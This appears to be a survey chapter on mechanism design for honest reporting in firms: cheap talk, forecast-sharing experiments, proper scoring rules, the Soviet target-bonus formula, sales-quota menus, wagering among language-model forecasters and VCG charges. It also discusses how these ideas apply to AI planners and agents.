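This result requires every combination of answers to be possible. Wolitzky describes a counterexample by Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi, in which the two quantities cannot add up to more than a known total. Team A then has a reason to understate B's figure, because that leaves room for a higher figure for A. A planner dividing fixed capacity may face this problem. The teams could also defeat the method by colluding. If each slightly overstates demand for the other's product, each gets more of what it wants and loses very little.

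### When each reporter holds a different piece

The three regional teams usually know different things, so the planner can't compare their answers. *Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for a yes-or-no decision. Every reporter leans towards yes, and their pieces of information are statistically independent. The planner makes no payments but can commit to a rule.

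Suppose North and East each test a new product and get a result of −1, 0 or 1, all equally likely. The firm gains the sum of the two results if it launches. The teams get that sum plus 3, so they want a launch whatever the results are. If one team knew both results, its report would be worthless. With two teams, the planner can use this rule:

| Sum of the two reports | Chance of launch |
|---|---|
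| −2 or −1 | None |
| 0 | Certain |
| 1 or 2 | One in three |

Suppose North's true result is 0. If East reports −1, North can turn a certain rejection into a certain launch by claiming 1. But if East reports 0, the same lie cuts the chance of a launch from 1 to 1/3. For North, these effects exactly balance, so it has no reason to lie. To get honest reports, the planner usually rejects the best products. Its average gain is 4/27, a third of the 12/27 it could gain if it knew the results.

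As the number of reporters grows, the best rule simplifies to accepting if the total is fairly high and rejecting if it is low or suspiciously high. The planner still does worse than it would with full information, however many reporters there are. The rule also seems risky when results are related. If a good product tends to do well in every region, unanimous enthusiasm may be honest, and the planner would be rejecting its best opportunities.

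The results with several reporters rest on different assumptions about what the reporters know, and collusion threatens each of them in a different way.

| Result | Who knows what | What the planner needs | What collusion could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and Morgan: opposed experts help | Both know the same number | Both biases | Stop the experts contradicting each other |
| Battaglini: two experts reveal everything | Both know all the numbers | The direction of each bias | Let each inflate what the other wants |
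| Best and colleagues: a planner can learn without cross-checking | Each knows a separate piece | The shared bias and a binding rule | Let teams aim for a total that the planner accepts |

The planner must know the biases in all three cases. It may realistically know them for a team on a published commission plan, but not for a team with a hidden promotion at stake, where it could choose the wrong adviser or ask the wrong question.

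### What people do in forecast-sharing experiments

In *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing*, Özer, Zheng and Chen (2011) tested standard theory in an experiment with pairs of participants. One played a supplier choosing how much capacity to build. The other played a manufacturer who had a private demand forecast and could send the supplier a report at no cost. The manufacturer had a reason to inflate the forecast to secure ample supply, so the theory predicts that the report will be unrelated to the forecast and that the supplier will ignore it.

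In an experiment by Özer and colleagues, manufacturers with higher private forecasts sent higher reports, and suppliers who received higher reports built more capacity, even without complex contracts or a chance to build a reputation. The researchers conclude that trust varies along a continuum, whereas earlier work on supply chains had assumed either complete trust or none. Several independent research groups later repeated the experiment in a large replication project and got consistent results.

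A report that rises with the true figure is not necessarily honest. A manufacturer's reports would correlate perfectly with the true figures even if it always added 200 units. The experiment does show, however, that a planner would lose useful information if it dismissed every report from an interested party as uninformative.

People may send informative reports because they dislike lying, as in the earlier example where the correction settled at 200 units. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) studies a reporter who can talk freely and also send a second kind of message that carries a penalty if falsified. As that penalty becomes small, the model's results approach those of pure cheap talk. So the dislike of lying would have to be fairly strong to explain the informative reports. Many participants may also never have worked out the most profitable strategy.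 The difference matters to a planner because honesty that comes from inexperience could fade as reporters gain experience.

The experiments with regional managers by Spiliotopoulou and colleagues, described earlier, are closer to the planner's situation. The system divided the common stock after everyone had seen actual demand, so a manager could gain from a false forecast only by changing the total order. Competition for the stock and uncertainty about demand both made forecast sharing less effective. As in the Özer experiment, the managers were neither fully truthful nor completely unreliable.

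Spiliotopoulou and colleagues also replaced the human planner with an automated one, so that the managers no longer had to guess how a person would react to their reports. Orders became less variable, but profit did not improve. This suggests that automating the decision does not solve the problem of misreporting.

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated the Özer design with 11 language models playing both manufacturer and supplier. They told the models to maximize profit and tested whether the manufacturer's reports rose with its private forecasts and whether the supplier's capacity rose with those reports. All 11 models passed the first test. All passed the second except the smallest, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which made no use of the reports it received as a supplier.

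The models matched the direction of human behaviour better than its variety. Across the study's nine experiments, their answers often clustered around a few values, while people's were spread out. Zhang and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of a larger Llama model. Its choices tended to match people's less well when it justified repeating the same decision round after round, especially in the forecast-sharing game.

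These models are old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The original experiment also appeared in print long before the models' training, so some of them may have learned its results. Resembling people is a low standard for a planner, since a supplier that believed every report completely would also pass the second test. Newer studies, covered in a later section, test more directly whether models discount reports from interested sources.

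## Paying for accurate forecasts

Cheap talk reveals so little because the reporter faces no penalty for a false report. If the planner later learns what happened, it can penalize errors. But penalties don't guarantee honest reports, because some formulas reward exaggeration.

Suppose North's largest customer may leave, and the planner asks North for the probability that the customer will stay. North believes it is 0.7. The planner counts the outcome as 1 if the customer stays and 0 if it leaves, and pays $1,000 minus $1,000 times the gap between North's number and the outcome. If North reports 0.7, it earns $700 when the customer stays and $300 when it leaves, which averages $580. Reporting 1 would earn it $1,000 or nothing, which averages $700, so North claims to be certain that the customer will stay.

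### Proper scoring rules

A *proper scoring rule* is a formula for paying a forecaster after the outcome is known, under which no other report earns more on average than the forecaster's true belief. It is *strictly proper* if every other report earns less on average. The best-known example is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Using this score, the planner could pay $1,000 minus $1,000 times the squared gap.

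Let *q* be the probability North believes and *r* the one it reports. The squared gap is (1 − *r*)² if the customer stays and *r*² if it leaves, so North expects it to be

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Both sides multiply out to *r*² − 2*qr* + *q*. North can't change *q*(1 − *q*) through its report, and (*r* − *q*)² is zero only if *r* equals *q*. North therefore does best to report exactly what it believes, which here earns $790 on average.

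The term (*r* − *q*)² determines how much North should expect to lose by lying. Reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 costs North $40 on average, but reporting 0.75 costs only $2.50, so small lies cost very little, as in the piano example.

The other term, *q*(1 − *q*), rewards North for gathering information. If North thinks the odds are even, it expects $750. If a phone call to the customer would settle the question, that rises to $1,000, so the call is worth $250 to the team. Straight-line sales pay gave North no such reason to improve its forecasts.

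The planner can also score forecasts of quantities, such as next quarter's demand. If the fine grows with the square of the error, North does best to report the average demand it expects. If the fine is the same for every unit of error in either direction, North does best to report the median, the level it thinks demand is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. If the fine is larger for errors in one direction, North shifts its forecast to make those errors less likely, by an amount the planner can calculate.

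### A target that the reporter chooses

The Soviet Union began using a formula of this kind in 1971. Under the older system, planners set each factory's target and rewarded the factory for exceeding it, so managers argued that they could produce very little. In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), Weitzman considers dropping targets and paying for output, much as Jensen later proposed. He objects that planners have to know in advance who will produce what. A shortage of parts can be a disaster for the factories that use them, while a surplus is practically worthless.

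The reform kept the target but let the factory choose it. Planners first gave the factory a tentative target and a tentative bonus for meeting it. The factory could then pick a different target. Its planned bonus rose by β (beta) for each unit it added to the target and fell by β for each unit it removed. At the end of the year, the factory gained α (alpha) for each unit it produced above its chosen target, or lost γ (gamma) for each unit below. For the scheme to work, β had to be larger than α and smaller than γ.

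Suppose α is 0.7, β is 1 and γ is 1.3. The tentative target is 100 units with a bonus of 50, and the factory knows it will produce 120.

| Target the factory picks | Planned bonus | Adjustment at the end | Bonus paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 20 units over, +14 | 64 |
| 120 | 70 | None | 70 |
| 140 | 90 | 20 units short, −26 | 64 |

A factory that knows its output therefore does best to tell the truth. If it is unsure, let *P* be the probability that it meets its target. Adding one more unit to the target earns the factory β for certain. If output exceeds the target, the factory loses α, because that unit no longer counts as surplus. If output falls short, the factory loses γ for one more missing unit. At the best target, the gain equals the expected loss:

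β = α*P* + γ(1 − *P*), which gives *P* = (γ − β)/(γ − α).

In the example, *P* is 0.3/0.6, so the factory picks a target it has a 50 percent chance of meeting. If γ were 2, *P* would be about 77 percent. North, whose demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 800 to 1,200 units, would then choose a target of about 892 instead of 1,000. The planner can choose how cautious the targets are, and it knows what chance of success each target reflects.

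The formula amounts to a commission with two fines. The factory earns β for each unit it produces, and loses β − α for each unit its target was too low or γ − β for each unit its target was too high. In the example, the commission is 1 and both fines are 0.3. So the formula keeps Jensen's straight-line pay and also gives the planner a usable forecast.

Weitzman recommends basing β on the value of a unit that the factory promised in advance, α on the value of a unit that arrives unexpectedly, and γ on the cost of a unit that fails to arrive. The factory then picks the target that is best for the economy. He found no sign that Soviet planners had worked out the rates this way. Published standards only required α to be at least 30 percent below β, and γ at least 30 percent above it.

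The same method works for cost estimates, if the planner counts costs as negative output. Weitzman suggests it for projects such as a pilot nuclear reactor, which a government may build mainly to learn what such reactors cost.

The factory can still game the scheme before the planner sets the tentative target. If the planner lowers that target from 100 to 90 but leaves the tentative bonus at 50, the factory earns 10 more whatever it goes on to produce. It therefore has an incentive to understate its capacity at this stage, even though it will choose an honest target afterwards. An AI planner should base the tentative target on information the reporter doesn't supply.

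Weitzman called the reform clever but withheld judgement on how it would work in practice. There were sporadic reports that factories had trouble understanding the procedure and that planners were unsure how strictly to apply the formula when something unforeseen happened.

### Why effort and truth pull apart

A salesperson in a bad market may work hard and still sell little. To reward effort, the firm should compare sales with what the territory could have produced, but often only the salesperson knows that. If the firm asks, the salesperson has a reason to name a low figure. Gonik (*Harvard Business Review*, 1978) described a scheme at IBM in Brazil intended to solve this problem. Each salesperson submitted a forecast, and pay depended on both the forecast and actual sales. Gonik reported that it worked well.

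Chen (2005) wrote the scheme as a formula in *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning*, and it has the same form as the Soviet one. Salespeople always earn more by selling more than they would by selling less under the same forecast, and they earn the most for a given level of sales if they forecast it exactly.

In Chen's model, sales are the sum of effort, market conditions and luck. The salesperson knows whether the market is good or bad, and the firm has to decide how much to produce before it sees the sales. Under Gonik's scheme, the firm can tell from the forecast which market it faces and set production to match. But the salesperson works equally hard in both markets, because an extra expected sale always earns the same commission.

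A firm can instead offer a *menu of contracts*, each with its own salary and commission rate, and learn about the market from the salesperson's choice. Suppose North could sell 1,100 units in a good market and 900 in a bad one, with each market equally likely. Hard work adds 100 units, but the team would work hard only for at least $500 in extra pay. The team could earn $10,000 elsewhere, and the firm makes $12 on each unit before it pays the team.

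The firm could get the team to work hard in a bad market by offering a salary of $5,500 and a commission of $5 per unit. The team would sell 1,000 units and earn $10,500, which just covers its effort and its outside offer. In a good market, the team could take the same contract, sell 1,200 units and earn $11,500, which is $1,000 more than it needs. The firm has to match that extra $1,000 in any contract meant for good markets.

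The firm could instead offer a choice between a flat salary of $10,000 and a $5 commission with a salary of just over $4,500. The team takes the commission only in a good market, which saves the firm almost $1,000. In a bad market, the team takes the flat salary and doesn't work hard. The firm then loses $1,200 in profit on the 100 units but saves $500 in pay, a net loss of $700. On average, the firm gains by giving up effort in bad markets so that it can pay less for an accurate forecast in good ones.

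Chen compared the schemes in 81 numerical examples. Gonik's scheme gave the firm 3.97 percent more profit on average than a single contract with a fixed salary and commission. A menu of two such contracts gave the firm an average of 4.27 percent more profit than Gonik's scheme. The menu's profit was still 8.82 percent below what the firm could earn if it could observe both the market and the salesperson's effort.

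The menu's advantage may not carry over to many real sales jobs. In all 81 examples, Chen's formula for the best menu sets the commission in a bad market to zero, so the salesperson makes no effort there. The firm can afford this because the market alone produces at least twice as many sales as the most effort worth paying for. A firm whose product sells little without a salesperson's effort could not afford this.

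Chen also points out that Gonik's scheme is simpler to run. Adding a sales territory requires only one new number, a quota, while the menu requires a salary and a commission for every possible state of the new market. An AI planner could easily calculate the larger menu, but the salespeople would still have to understand it.

### Fines when the forecast decides the stock

A sales forecast often changes how much the team can sell, because the planner uses it to decide how much to make. A factory's target in the Soviet formula has no such effect on how much the factory can produce. Scheele, Ulrich Thonemann and Marco Slikker studied how large the fines must be when the forecast affects what can be sold.

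Suppose the planner makes exactly as many units as North forecasts, and North earns its $10 commission on each sale. At the honest midpoint of 1,000, adding a unit to the forecast earns North $5 on average, because that unit has a 50 percent chance of selling. Equal fines for high and low forecasts cancel out at the midpoint, so North still gains $5 by adding the unit. With a fine of $20 per unit in both directions, North would forecast 1,040. To remove the reason to exaggerate, the fine for each unit too high must be $10 more than the fine for each unit too low.

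Equal fines at least stop the spiral in which the planner subtracts an exaggeration and North adds it back. With $20 fines, it settles when North adds 50 units and the planner subtracts 50, so the planner knows the exact midpoint.

Scheele tested the fines on 64 people, half of whom forecast demand while the other half decided how much to order. The true midpoint varied around 100 units, and participants changed partners every round. A second experiment later tested new fines on another 32 people. The table shows some of the results, with all payments in the experiment's own currency.

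| Commission | Fine per unit too high | Fine per unit too low | Overstatement if only money mattered | Actual average overstatement | Average cost of wrong orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0 | Forecast uninformative | 40.7 | 374 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20.2 | 3.9 | 267 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 38.4 | 1.2 | 285 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −16.7 | 298 |
| 10 | 12 | 10 (second experiment) | 14.2 | −0.2 | 273 |
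| 10 | 7 | 5 (second experiment) | 29.0 | 3.6 | 273 |

People exaggerated much less than the theory predicted. With fines of 10 and 0, which should have produced honest forecasts, they forecast almost 17 units too low. Scheele explains this with two adjustments to the theory. On average, forecasters weighed a fine about 3.6 times as heavily as an equal amount of commission. They also disliked distorting a forecast, as if each unit of distortion cost them 1.8 units of currency. With these adjustments, the fine for high forecasts has to exceed the fine for low ones by only about 2 to 4 units, instead of 10. Scheele chose the fines in the last two rows of the table on that basis, and the new participants' forecasts were nearly honest.

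The University of Cologne's *Using the right incentives to improve forecast accuracy* reports that heavier penalties for high forecasts delivered the best results. Forecasts were indeed most honest under those penalties. The commission encourages forecasters only to exaggerate, so the fines have to discourage high forecasts more than low ones. Scheele proves that unequal fines can reach any given level of honesty at a lower expected cost to the forecaster than equal ones. However, the cost of wrong orders did not differ significantly, averaging 267 with equal fines of 10 and 273 with fines of 12 for high forecasts and 10 for low ones. The people placing the orders had apparently learned to correct for a small, steady exaggeration. Honest forecasts matter more when other departments also use them without knowing how much to subtract.

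A planner should not copy these fines for AI reporters. An agent that cares only about its payments would overstate demand by about 14 units under the fines of 12 and 10, and by 29 under the fines of 7 and 5. The planner would have to measure how its own agents respond and set the fines accordingly.

### Wagers among several forecasters

If several forecasters answer the same question, the planner must also decide how much weight to give each one. In a *wagering mechanism*, each forecaster submits a forecast and stakes some credit on it, and the planner uses the stakes as weights. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) designed WALLA, a wagering mechanism for language models, in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*.

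After the outcome, WALLA gives each forecast a score, such as the Brier score. A forecaster that staked *w* then receives

*w* × (own score − baseline − *cw*).

The baseline depends only on how well the other forecasters did, and the constant *c* penalizes large stakes. A forecaster's report affects only its own score, so with a proper scoring rule, it does best by forecasting truthfully, whatever the others report. This makes the forecasts strategyproof, as long as the forecaster cares only about this payout.

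Suppose *c* is 0.5, the value Luo and colleagues used, and North's agent expects to score 0.9 against a baseline of 0.7. It expects to earn 0.015 if it stakes 0.1, 0.02 if it stakes 0.2, and nothing if it stakes 0.4. Its best stake is 0.2, which equals its expected advantage over the baseline. An agent that expects to do worse than the others stakes nothing, so the planner ignores its forecast.

An older mechanism by Nicolas Lambert and colleagues compares each forecaster with an average that includes the forecaster itself, and doesn't charge for large stakes. The payouts always add up to zero, but a forecaster's best stake is either nothing or as much as the rules allow, so the planner can't tell from the stake whether the forecaster's advantage is slight or large. Telling the truth may also stop being the best strategy if forecasters revise their beliefs after seeing the other reports.

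WALLA fixes both problems, but the planner may have to put in money. With Luo and colleagues' settings, the planner can lose at most 0.5 points per question, however many forecasters take part. A larger *c* lowers this limit but also makes everyone stake less.

The choice of baseline involves another trade-off. If the baseline is the average of the other forecasters' scores, an agent that knows nothing can sometimes make a guaranteed profit. For example, suppose two others stake equal amounts on probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Under the Brier score, their average score is 0.66 whatever happens. An agent that reports 0.5 always scores 0.75, so it gains from any small stake. The planner can prevent this by averaging the other forecasts first and then scoring the average. But then an agent may earn more when a rival's forecast improves, which an ordinary competition would not allow.

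Luo and colleagues tested WALLA on four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They left the models unchanged and trained a small add-on network for each to set its stake from the model's internal state. In one test, four copies of a medical model answered questions about biomedical research, but only one copy received the relevant abstract. Averaging all four equally gave 71.7 percent accuracy, WALLA gave 87.0 percent, and a system with access to the internals of all the models reached 87.8 percent. Copies without the abstract had learned to stake almost nothing.

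Another test used artificial forecasting questions in which the evidence often made the informed copy less certain. A method that gave more weight to confident copies did worse than weighting all copies equally, because the uninformed copies were more confident. WALLA gave the informed copy the largest weight every time, but its combined forecasts became less accurate as the number of copies grew from 4 to 12.

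When four different models answered medical exam questions, WALLA reached 81.2 percent accuracy, compared with 79.8 percent for the best single model. On a broader test of general knowledge, it did no better than the best single model.

These results show that models can learn to recognize when they know more than others. They are not evidence that models report honestly under WALLA, because nothing in the training could have taught the unchanged models to distort their forecasts. The case for honesty depends on the proof and therefore on its assumptions.

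### Where the assumptions fail

Most of the calculations above assume that the reporter cares only about its average payment. Suppose North is risk-averse and values money by its square root, so that $400 is worth twice as much to it as $100. Under the $1,000 Brier payment, it would then report about 65 percent when it believes 70, because a less extreme report narrows the gap between its possible payments. Weitzman shows that risk-averse managers paid under the Soviet formula choose targets they are more likely to meet. The planner can avoid the problem by turning the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. An honest report of 70 percent would give North a 79 percent chance of winning $1,000, and any other report would lower that chance, so North would do best to report honestly whatever its attitude to risk.

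A reporter that can influence the outcome may make its forecast come true. If North earns money only for accuracy, it can report that its customer has no chance of staying, neglect the customer and collect the full $1,000. The Soviet formula prevents this kind of sabotage because producing more always pays more. Scheele's fines of 12 and 10 would not prevent it, because the fine of 10 for each unit above the forecast cancels the commission of 10. This weakness couldn't show up in the experiment because the forecasters had no control over demand. Fines of 7 and 5 would be safer for a real sales team because they would leave a reward of 5 for each extra sale.

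A forecaster's influence over the outcome can also help the planner. Weitzman considers a factory that can make up a shortfall with extra work. If the extra work costs less than the penalty γ, the factory will always meet its target. Suppose γ is 1.3 and extra work costs 1.1 per unit. The factory then chooses a target that it would reach only a quarter of the time with normal effort, and works harder when necessary. The planner can rely on the factory to meet the target, but the target no longer shows what the factory would produce with normal effort.

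The formulas also assume that a report won't worsen the terms offered later. The Soviet reform tried to limit this problem, known as the ratchet effect, by fixing the rates for five years, but Weitzman notes that the authorities had a history of adjusting bonus schemes when some factories earned much more than others.

Finally, the reporter must have no other stake in what the planner does with the forecast, or the planner must know the stake and offset it, as Scheele's fines do. Suppose each percentage point North adds to its reported probability also brings the team $2 in other benefits, such as a larger budget. Under the $1,000 Brier payment, North would overstate the probability by 10 points. Raising the maximum payment to $10,000 would reduce the exaggeration to 1 point, but the planner would pay thousands of dollars for a single forecast.

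## Allocation rules that make truth the best report

The payments in the previous section depend on an outcome that the planner eventually sees, but many decisions never produce one. If the planner lends its engineers to North and East, nobody finds out what West would have done with them, so the planner can't score West's claim about how much it needed them. The planner can still get an honest report from West if it carefully chooses the rule that turns reports into decisions and charges.

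### The revelation principle

One rule from the section on biased reports lets North, which wants 40 more units than the planner does, choose any production level up to 1,360. North then chooses its midpoint plus 40, or 1,360 if that is lower. The planner could get the same result by asking North for the midpoint and promising to make 40 units more than North reports, up to the same limit. North has no reason to exaggerate, because the planner already adds the 40 extra units North wants.

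The *revelation principle* generalises this trick. For any equilibrium of any scheme, there is another scheme that asks reporters for their private information, produces the same outcomes, and has truthful answers as an equilibrium. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) sketches the proof. The planner takes each reporter's answer, works out what message a reporter with that information would have sent in the original scheme, and acts as if it had received that message. A reporter who lies only gets the treatment that a different message would have earned in the original scheme, where the reporter could have sent that message but preferred not to.

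A planner looking for the best possible rule can therefore limit its search to rules under which truthful reporting is each party's best choice. But such a rule may be wasteful, and in North's case it results in 40 unwanted units in most quarters. A rule with an honest equilibrium may also have dishonest ones. For example, if the planner rewards North and East for matching each other's reports, both may decide to pad them. Eric Maskin addressed this problem in his work on implementation by looking for schemes in which every equilibrium is good.

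The revelation principle also does not describe how firms actually behave. Arya, Glover and Sunder (1998), in *Earnings Management and the Revelation Principle*, list three assumptions behind it: reporters can pass on everything they know at no cost, the contract can take any form, and the planner can commit in advance to how it will use the reports. They find it hard to think of any real relationship, including marriage, that meets all three.

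One of their examples shows how a planner can do better by tolerating a lie. A manager privately sees earnings of 0, 1 or 2, all equally likely, pays the owner a dividend and keeps the rest. The firm's controls prevent large lies, so a manager with 2 can claim 1 but not 0, and a manager with 1 can claim 0. If the owner insists on truthful reports, the dividend has to be zero in every case, since any manager who owed more for telling the truth would claim one less. If the owner instead demands 2 from anyone who reports more than 0, a manager with 1 lies and pays nothing, but a manager with 2 has to pay, and the owner collects 2/3 on average. The revelation principle fails here because the manager can make only one claim. If he could report every claim the controls allow him, a truthful scheme would do just as well.

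Commitment is harder to arrange. Arya and colleagues model an owner who can't promise to keep a manager after one bad year and so fires managers too often. Such an owner can gain by letting managers smooth their reported earnings, because smoothing hides a single bad year but still exposes a long run of them. The planner in North's case also has trouble committing, because it has a reason to break its promise once it knows the midpoint. A firm could write the promise into the planner's software, but North would believe the promise only if nobody could easily override it.

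### Charging for what a report displaces

Suppose the planner has two engineering slots next quarter, and three divisions can each use one. A slot is worth $50,000 to North, $40,000 to East and $30,000 to West, but only the division knows its own figure. If slots are free, every division will claim a huge value. If each winner pays what it claimed, North will try to claim just enough to win.

Edward Clarke found a charge in 1971 that avoids both problems. The planner gives the slots to the two divisions with the highest claims. Each winner then pays what economists call the *pivot charge*, which is the value the other divisions lose because that winner took part. Without North, East and West would have had slots worth a total of $70,000 to them. With North, only East gets a slot, worth $40,000, so North pays the $30,000 difference. East also pays $30,000 by the same calculation, and West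 pays nothing.

| West claims | Winners | West pays | West's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 (the truth) | North, East | $0 | $0 |
| $39,000 | North, East | $0 | $0 |
| $45,000 | North, West | $40,000 | −$10,000 |
| $60,000 | North, West | $40,000 | −$10,000 |

If West claims $45,000, it takes East's slot but must pay East's claim of $40,000 for something worth $30,000 to West. North can't gain by understating its value. It pays $30,000 whether it claims $50,000 or $31,000, and if it claims less than $30,000, it loses the slot and the $20,000 gain that came with it. The rule is strategyproof, and the planner never needs to find out what anyone did with an engineer.

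The rule works for much larger decisions because of what each division ends up with:

net gain = own true value + others' reported value − the most the others could have had without it.

A division can't affect the last term. The planner picks the decision with the highest total reported value, so a division that reports truthfully makes the planner maximise the same sum that the division wants to maximise. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, worked out the general version, in which the last term can be any amount that doesn't depend on the division's report.

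Groves designed his rule for firms and compared it with two common pay plans. One pays managers only when they make the right decision, so the boss must already know what that decision is. The other shares the firm's total profit, which requires the boss to know much less, but one manager's bad decision cuts everyone's pay. Under Groves's rule, each manager receives their own unit's profit plus what the boss expects the other units to earn, given the reports, minus a fixed amount. When units compete for a resource, the rule works like a price for that resource, though the price may differ between units.

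In *Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm*, Groves and Loeb (1979) used the idea to evaluate division managers. Headquarters makes the decision that would be best if every report were true, then judges each manager on the division's realised profit. If a manager's report changed the decision, headquarters subtracts the total profit that the other divisions lose from the change, according to their own reports. In the example, North's evaluation would be its profit from the engineer minus the $30,000 that West reported it could have made. Reporting honestly is again each manager's best choice, whatever the others report.

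Groves and Loeb assume that managers know their own divisions perfectly and work as hard as they should. *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* (1984) allows for managers who dislike effort. It finds that a reinterpreted Groves scheme still makes truth the best report in a case without uncertainty, whereas profit sharing generally stops working.

*Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* (1982) raises a more basic objection. If managers don't care which division gets the resource, headquarters can simply ask them, and much of the literature at the time gave no reason why they would care. A planner should therefore find out what the manager gains from winning a slot and whether paying the charge leaves the manager worse off. If North's manager would lose any unspent budget in December anyway, a $30,000 charge in November may cost that manager nothing.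 A later section combines the pivot charge with payments for accurate forecasts.

### What the charges take for granted

**Refunding the payments can reward misreporting.** The planner collects $60,000 for the two slots. If it returns $20,000 to each division to be fair, West can gain by claiming $39,000. West still gets no slot, but North and East now pay $39,000 each, and West's refund rises to $26,000.

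Joint projects can have the opposite problem. Say a data system costs $100,000 and is worth $50,000, $40,000 and $30,000 to the three divisions. In the simplest version of the scheme, each division pays the cost minus what the others claim. They pay $30,000, $20,000 and $10,000, which leaves the firm $40,000 short. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont (1979) with showing that charges of this kind don't balance in general.

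This is a smaller problem inside a firm than among independent parties, because headquarters can keep a surplus or cover a shortage. Groves also suggests treating the sums as "success indicators" instead of cash, in which case they needn't balance. If the books must balance, a scheme by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet can balance them, but telling the truth is then a reporter's best choice only on average, and only if the others are truthful. Some reporters would also prefer to stay out, so the scheme works only where the planner can make them take part. A firm can usually require this of its divisions, but not of its suppliers.

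If a voluntary joint project needs everyone's consent, the chance of funding it tends to zero as the group grows. The Academy suggests this may be why French villages, which required unanimity, were slower than English ones to drain marshes and enclose fields.

**Each reporter has to act alone.** North and East could ask West to claim zero in return for a favour. Both would then get their slots free, saving $60,000 between them, and West would lose nothing by agreeing. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (Lovén, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) designs a market with Clarke's charges for AI agents that buy computing services, and explicitly makes no claim that the market resists collusion. The danger is greater when AI reporters can message each other or run on the same model.

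**The planner has to find the best allocation.** A planner that uses a shortcut can give reporters a reason to lie. Suppose it has 10 engineer-weeks. North wants 6 weeks, worth $66,000 to it, while East and West each want 5, worth $50,000 and $45,000. The best plan serves East and West. A planner that fills requests in order of value per week serves North first and then has only 4 weeks left, which is too few for East or West.

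If East tells the truth to this planner, it gets nothing. If it claims $56,000, it moves to the front of the queue, and West takes the remaining 5 weeks. East pays a charge of $21,000 and gains $29,000. It would have gained the same $29,000 by reporting honestly to a planner that found the best plan. Lovén and colleagues also found in simulations that truthfulness failed where the planner missed the best plan. Their simple allocation rule missed it in 14.7 percent of rounds under heavy load when services drew on partly overlapping resources, but never when resources were separate or nested. Pivot charges can't be relied on to keep reporters honest when a language model divides a budget by judgement, without solving for the optimum.

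**Reporters have to know their own values.** Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, study people who can say which of two options they prefer but can't put a price on either, such as households asked to shift their electricity use. The planner estimates costs from these comparisons and then applies Clarke's charges. A household can gain at most the estimation error by lying. That error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about four times as many.

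**One reporter's information must not change what a slot is worth to another.** This is the most damaging limit for a firm whose teams sell in related markets. Suppose there is one slot for developing a tool that only North has tested. If the test went well, the slot is worth $50,000 to North and $80,000 to East. If it went badly, the slot is worth $30,000 to North and $10,000 to East, so the planner wants to give the slot to East after a good test and to North after a bad one.

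To get North to report a good test truthfully and give up the slot, the planner has to pay it at least $50,000 more for saying "good" than for saying "bad". But if the difference is above $30,000, North will also say "good" after a bad test. No payment makes North truthful in both cases, because it wants the slot more after a good test, which is when it should give it up.

*Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2001) shows that when each reporter knows several different things that affect the others' values, payments can secure both honesty and the best decision only in special cases. Groves's model avoids this problem by assuming that each unit's results depend only on its own situation, its own manager and the central decision. That assumption fails in some fairly ordinary cases, such as when a competitor's plans or a fault in a shared product affects several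 units.

### Do prompts break the theorem?

Economists often call these schemes Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, or VCG, partly after William Vickrey, who had the basic idea in 1961. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) argues that VCG fails for language-model agents because the same model may prefer outcome A under one prompt and outcome B under another, whereas a person is assumed to have one set of preferences. Guo's theorem is that, for any payments, an agent can profit by lying under some assignment of prompts. In the proof, the agent does this by reporting the values it would have had under a different prompt.

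The proof has a sign error. Clarke's rule charges a reporter for the value others lose, while Guo's formula charges for the value others receive. Applied to the engineering slots, Guo's version would *pay* West $40,000 for taking East's slot, so West would lie. Let *D* be how much more the agent values the honest outcome than the dishonest one, and let α (alpha) be how much more the others value the honest outcome than the dishonest one. Guo finds that the lie gains α − *D*, which can be positive. With Clarke's sign, the lie loses *D* + α, which can't be negative because the planner picks the honest outcome only if its total value is at least as high as the dishonest outcome's.

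The remaining objection, that prompts can change preferences, doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem takes a reporter's values as given at the time of the report. If one prompt makes a slot worth $50,000 to an agent and another makes it worth $20,000, the agent does best to report $50,000 under the first prompt and $20,000 under the second. Guo's proof itself compares the honest report with the lie using the values from a single prompt. The objection is to the premise of fixed values, so it matters only where that premise is false.

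An agent may truthfully report values that nobody holds if its prompt misstates what the division wants, or if someone changes the prompt after the agent reports. But if West's staff write a prompt telling their agent that a slot is worth $45,000 when it is worth $30,000, West still pays $40,000 for it. The charge gives whoever writes the prompt a reason to state values accurately, as long as the same people bear the cost. A planner should therefore lock the prompts before it asks for reports, and charge the divisions rather than their agents, since an agent with no budget of its own has nothing to lose.

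Guo's recommended alternative, an *obviously strategy-proof* scheme, is sensible even without the theorem. At every point where a reporter has to choose, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of deviating. The planner could announce a price for an engineering slot and raise it until only two divisions remain. West would drop out at $30,000, and North and East would pay that price, as under Clarke's rule. West doesn't need to work through a formula to see that if it stayed in longer, any slot it won would cost more than the slot is worth to it. Guo reports that four older models, including GPT-4, missed the best strategy in 11 to 19 percent of test games that needed at most two steps of foresight.

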